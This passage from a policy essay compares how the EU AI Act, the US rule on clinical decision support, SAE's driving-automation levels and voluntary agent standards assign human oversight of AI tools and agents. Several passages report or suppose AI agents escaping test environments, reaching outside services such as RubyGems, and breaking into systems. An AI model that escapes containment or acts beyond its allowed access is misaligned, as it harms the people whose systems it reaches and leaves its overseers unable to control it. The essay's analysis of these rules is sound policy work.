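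Another reply is that the exception for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. An escaped agent does end up in the real world, but its developers never meant to test it there. A court could decide either way on whether the escape counts as real-world testing.

Whether a company's duties applied at the time of an incident could depend on what the company does afterward, even though the damage is the same. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test in June. If the company sells the model in September, the Commission has a good argument that the company's duties already applied in June. If the company abandons the model in August and never uses it for its products, the argument for exemption is much stronger.

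This is partly because product law suits tools better than agents. A medical program that only displays answers can't hurt patients while its developers are testing it on old records, so it is reasonable to regulate it mainly at release, but an agent that can reach the internet can do harm on its first day of testing.

Reporting duties have the same problem. According to Soares, the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. So the Commission seems to think the duties cover at least some tests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

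*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

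Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this would have little effect if the model was never on that market.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

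American medical device law comes closest to Karnofsky's idea of a tool that shows its reasoning and leaves the action to a person. In 2016 Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that some "clinical decision support" software is not a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
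2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

A program for treating high blood pressure might read a patient's age, kidney results and current medicines, then list three suitable drugs. Beside each drug, it might show the guideline passage and the patient data behind the suggestion. A doctor could check both and disagree, so this program is probably not a medical device.

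Suppose a second program lists the same three drugs, but a neural network picked them and the doctor sees only a score for each. The doctor can't review the basis for the recommendation, so the program fails the fourth condition and is a device. The maker can still sell it but has to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules, which depend on the risk and may require the agency's permission before sale.

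The first condition is cruder because it excludes any software that analyses medical images. The breast-screening software in the Swedish trial would therefore be a medical device in the United States, even though radiologists can check the mammograms themselves. Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption either, because patients aren't health professionals.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously held that software should offer a list of options rather than a single answer. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The guidance describes how the agency interprets and enforces the statute, but it isn't binding as the statute is.

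Of all the rules discussed here, this one deals most directly with whether a person has something to check the output against, which is one of the conditions under which human review works best. But it depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether busy doctors do. Language models also make the condition harder to apply, because a model can output a fluent explanation with real citations that doesn't reflect how it arrived at the recommendation. The doctor can still check whether the citations support the drug, but can't tell what else influenced the choice.

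### Who watches the road

The 0-to-5 scale for automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Its standard, J3016, divides driving into jobs and assigns each one to the person or the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
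| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The most important distinction is between levels 2 and 3. BlueCruise is level 2, so its driver has to keep watching, while a passenger in one of Waymo's level 4 taxis can sleep. The levels don't measure driving skill, so a level 2 system might drive more smoothly than a level 4 shuttle that moves slowly around a car park.

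J3016 is a voluntary standard that assigns roles in driving but does not establish who pays for a crash. It gains legal force where lawmakers adopt it. California's rules for testing driverless cars use its levels, and American safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving systems at level 2 and above. Once the main provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driving seat will generally not be criminally responsible for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on.

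Agents have no accepted equivalent of the line between levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. A programmer who lets a coding agent run for a day with automatic approval is supposed to be responsible for the result, like a level 2 driver, but watches it very little. Feng and colleagues' five levels describe the roles a user can play, but no major law requires developers to state which one they expect.

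A level 4 car also works only under set conditions, such as certain streets and weather. A developer of a general agent would struggle to list such conditions, because the product's appeal is that it works nearly anywhere.

### Voluntary standards for agents

Governments and standards bodies have started to write documents specifically about agents, but none of the main ones is binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess risks before deploying an agent, limit which data and software it can reach, and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as large payments or deleting records. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works.

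An organisation could use these limits to restrict a general model to one job, as with the airline agent and its fixed functions. The framework creates no new penalties, but an organisation that ignores it can still break existing laws, such as those on personal data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST wants industry to develop shared standards for agents, and is studying their security and how to identify them. For example, a bank needs to know whether a request comes from a customer or the customer's agent, and what the customer has allowed that agent to do. With that information, the bank could more easily enforce a rule such as "this agent may read the account but not make payments". NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

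The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have dealt with control more abstractly. Their 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers whether a person or another system can observe and change an AI system's state and take control of it, including how long the handover takes. Developers can use the specification to describe control, but it doesn't set a level of control that every product must reach.

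ISO/IEC 22989, an earlier standard from the same bodies, calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention. By that definition, a Claude system that directs subagents for days towards a user's goal would arguably be highly automated but not autonomous. A company could therefore tell a regulator that its agent isn't autonomous and be correct under this standard, even though the claim would be wrong under another.

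### One model under several rules

The regimes ask different questions, and only some of them have legal force.

| Rule or standard | What it tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Purpose, and influence on decisions | Law, but the high-risk duties haven't started |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can oversee the system | Law, but not yet applicable |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Range of tasks, with computation and type of output as indicators | Binding and enforceable |
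| US decision-support rule | Whether a professional can review the basis | Binding statute, with non-binding guidance |
| SAE J3016 | Who watches the road and who takes over | Voluntary, unless a law adopts it |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Access, approval and accountability | Voluntary |
| NIST's agent initiative | Security and identity of agents | Voluntary, still developing |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Whether someone can observe and take control | Voluntary |

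Most of these tests work reasonably well for a product with one job, but less well for a general model that can be used as either a tool or an agent. Suppose a hospital uses GPT-6 Astra as a tool that lists treatment options beside the relevant guideline passages. Later that day, someone connects it to the records system and lets it order blood tests, which makes it an agent.

The change wouldn't affect how the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply, because the model and the computation behind it are the same. OpenAI would have to consider in general how customers might use the model, but it might never hear about this hospital. In the United States, the morning's use might be exempt as decision support, but the exemption wouldn't cover the afternoon's use, which goes beyond giving recommendations to a professional.

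How American law regulates medical devices depends mainly on the maker's intended use for the product, and a company can sell a general assistant without making any medical claims. A specialist program that suggests blood-pressure drugs may therefore face closer scrutiny than a general model that gives the same advice and can also order the tests. That would reward companies for building general systems, the opposite of what supporters of narrow tools want.

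Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Once the high-risk rules start, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would become responsible for testing, documentation and oversight. This works best when a company deliberately buys and configures software. If one recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, the employer may not know it is being used this way.

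The driving automation standard J3016 offers a better model for this problem. It assigns a level to the feature that is switched on, not to the whole car, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. An AI law could likewise attach duties to the permissions a user turns on. A hospital's AI system would carry one set of duties for listing treatments, and another for ordering tests once the hospital connected it to the records system. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave out the permission check, as they could other checks in software.
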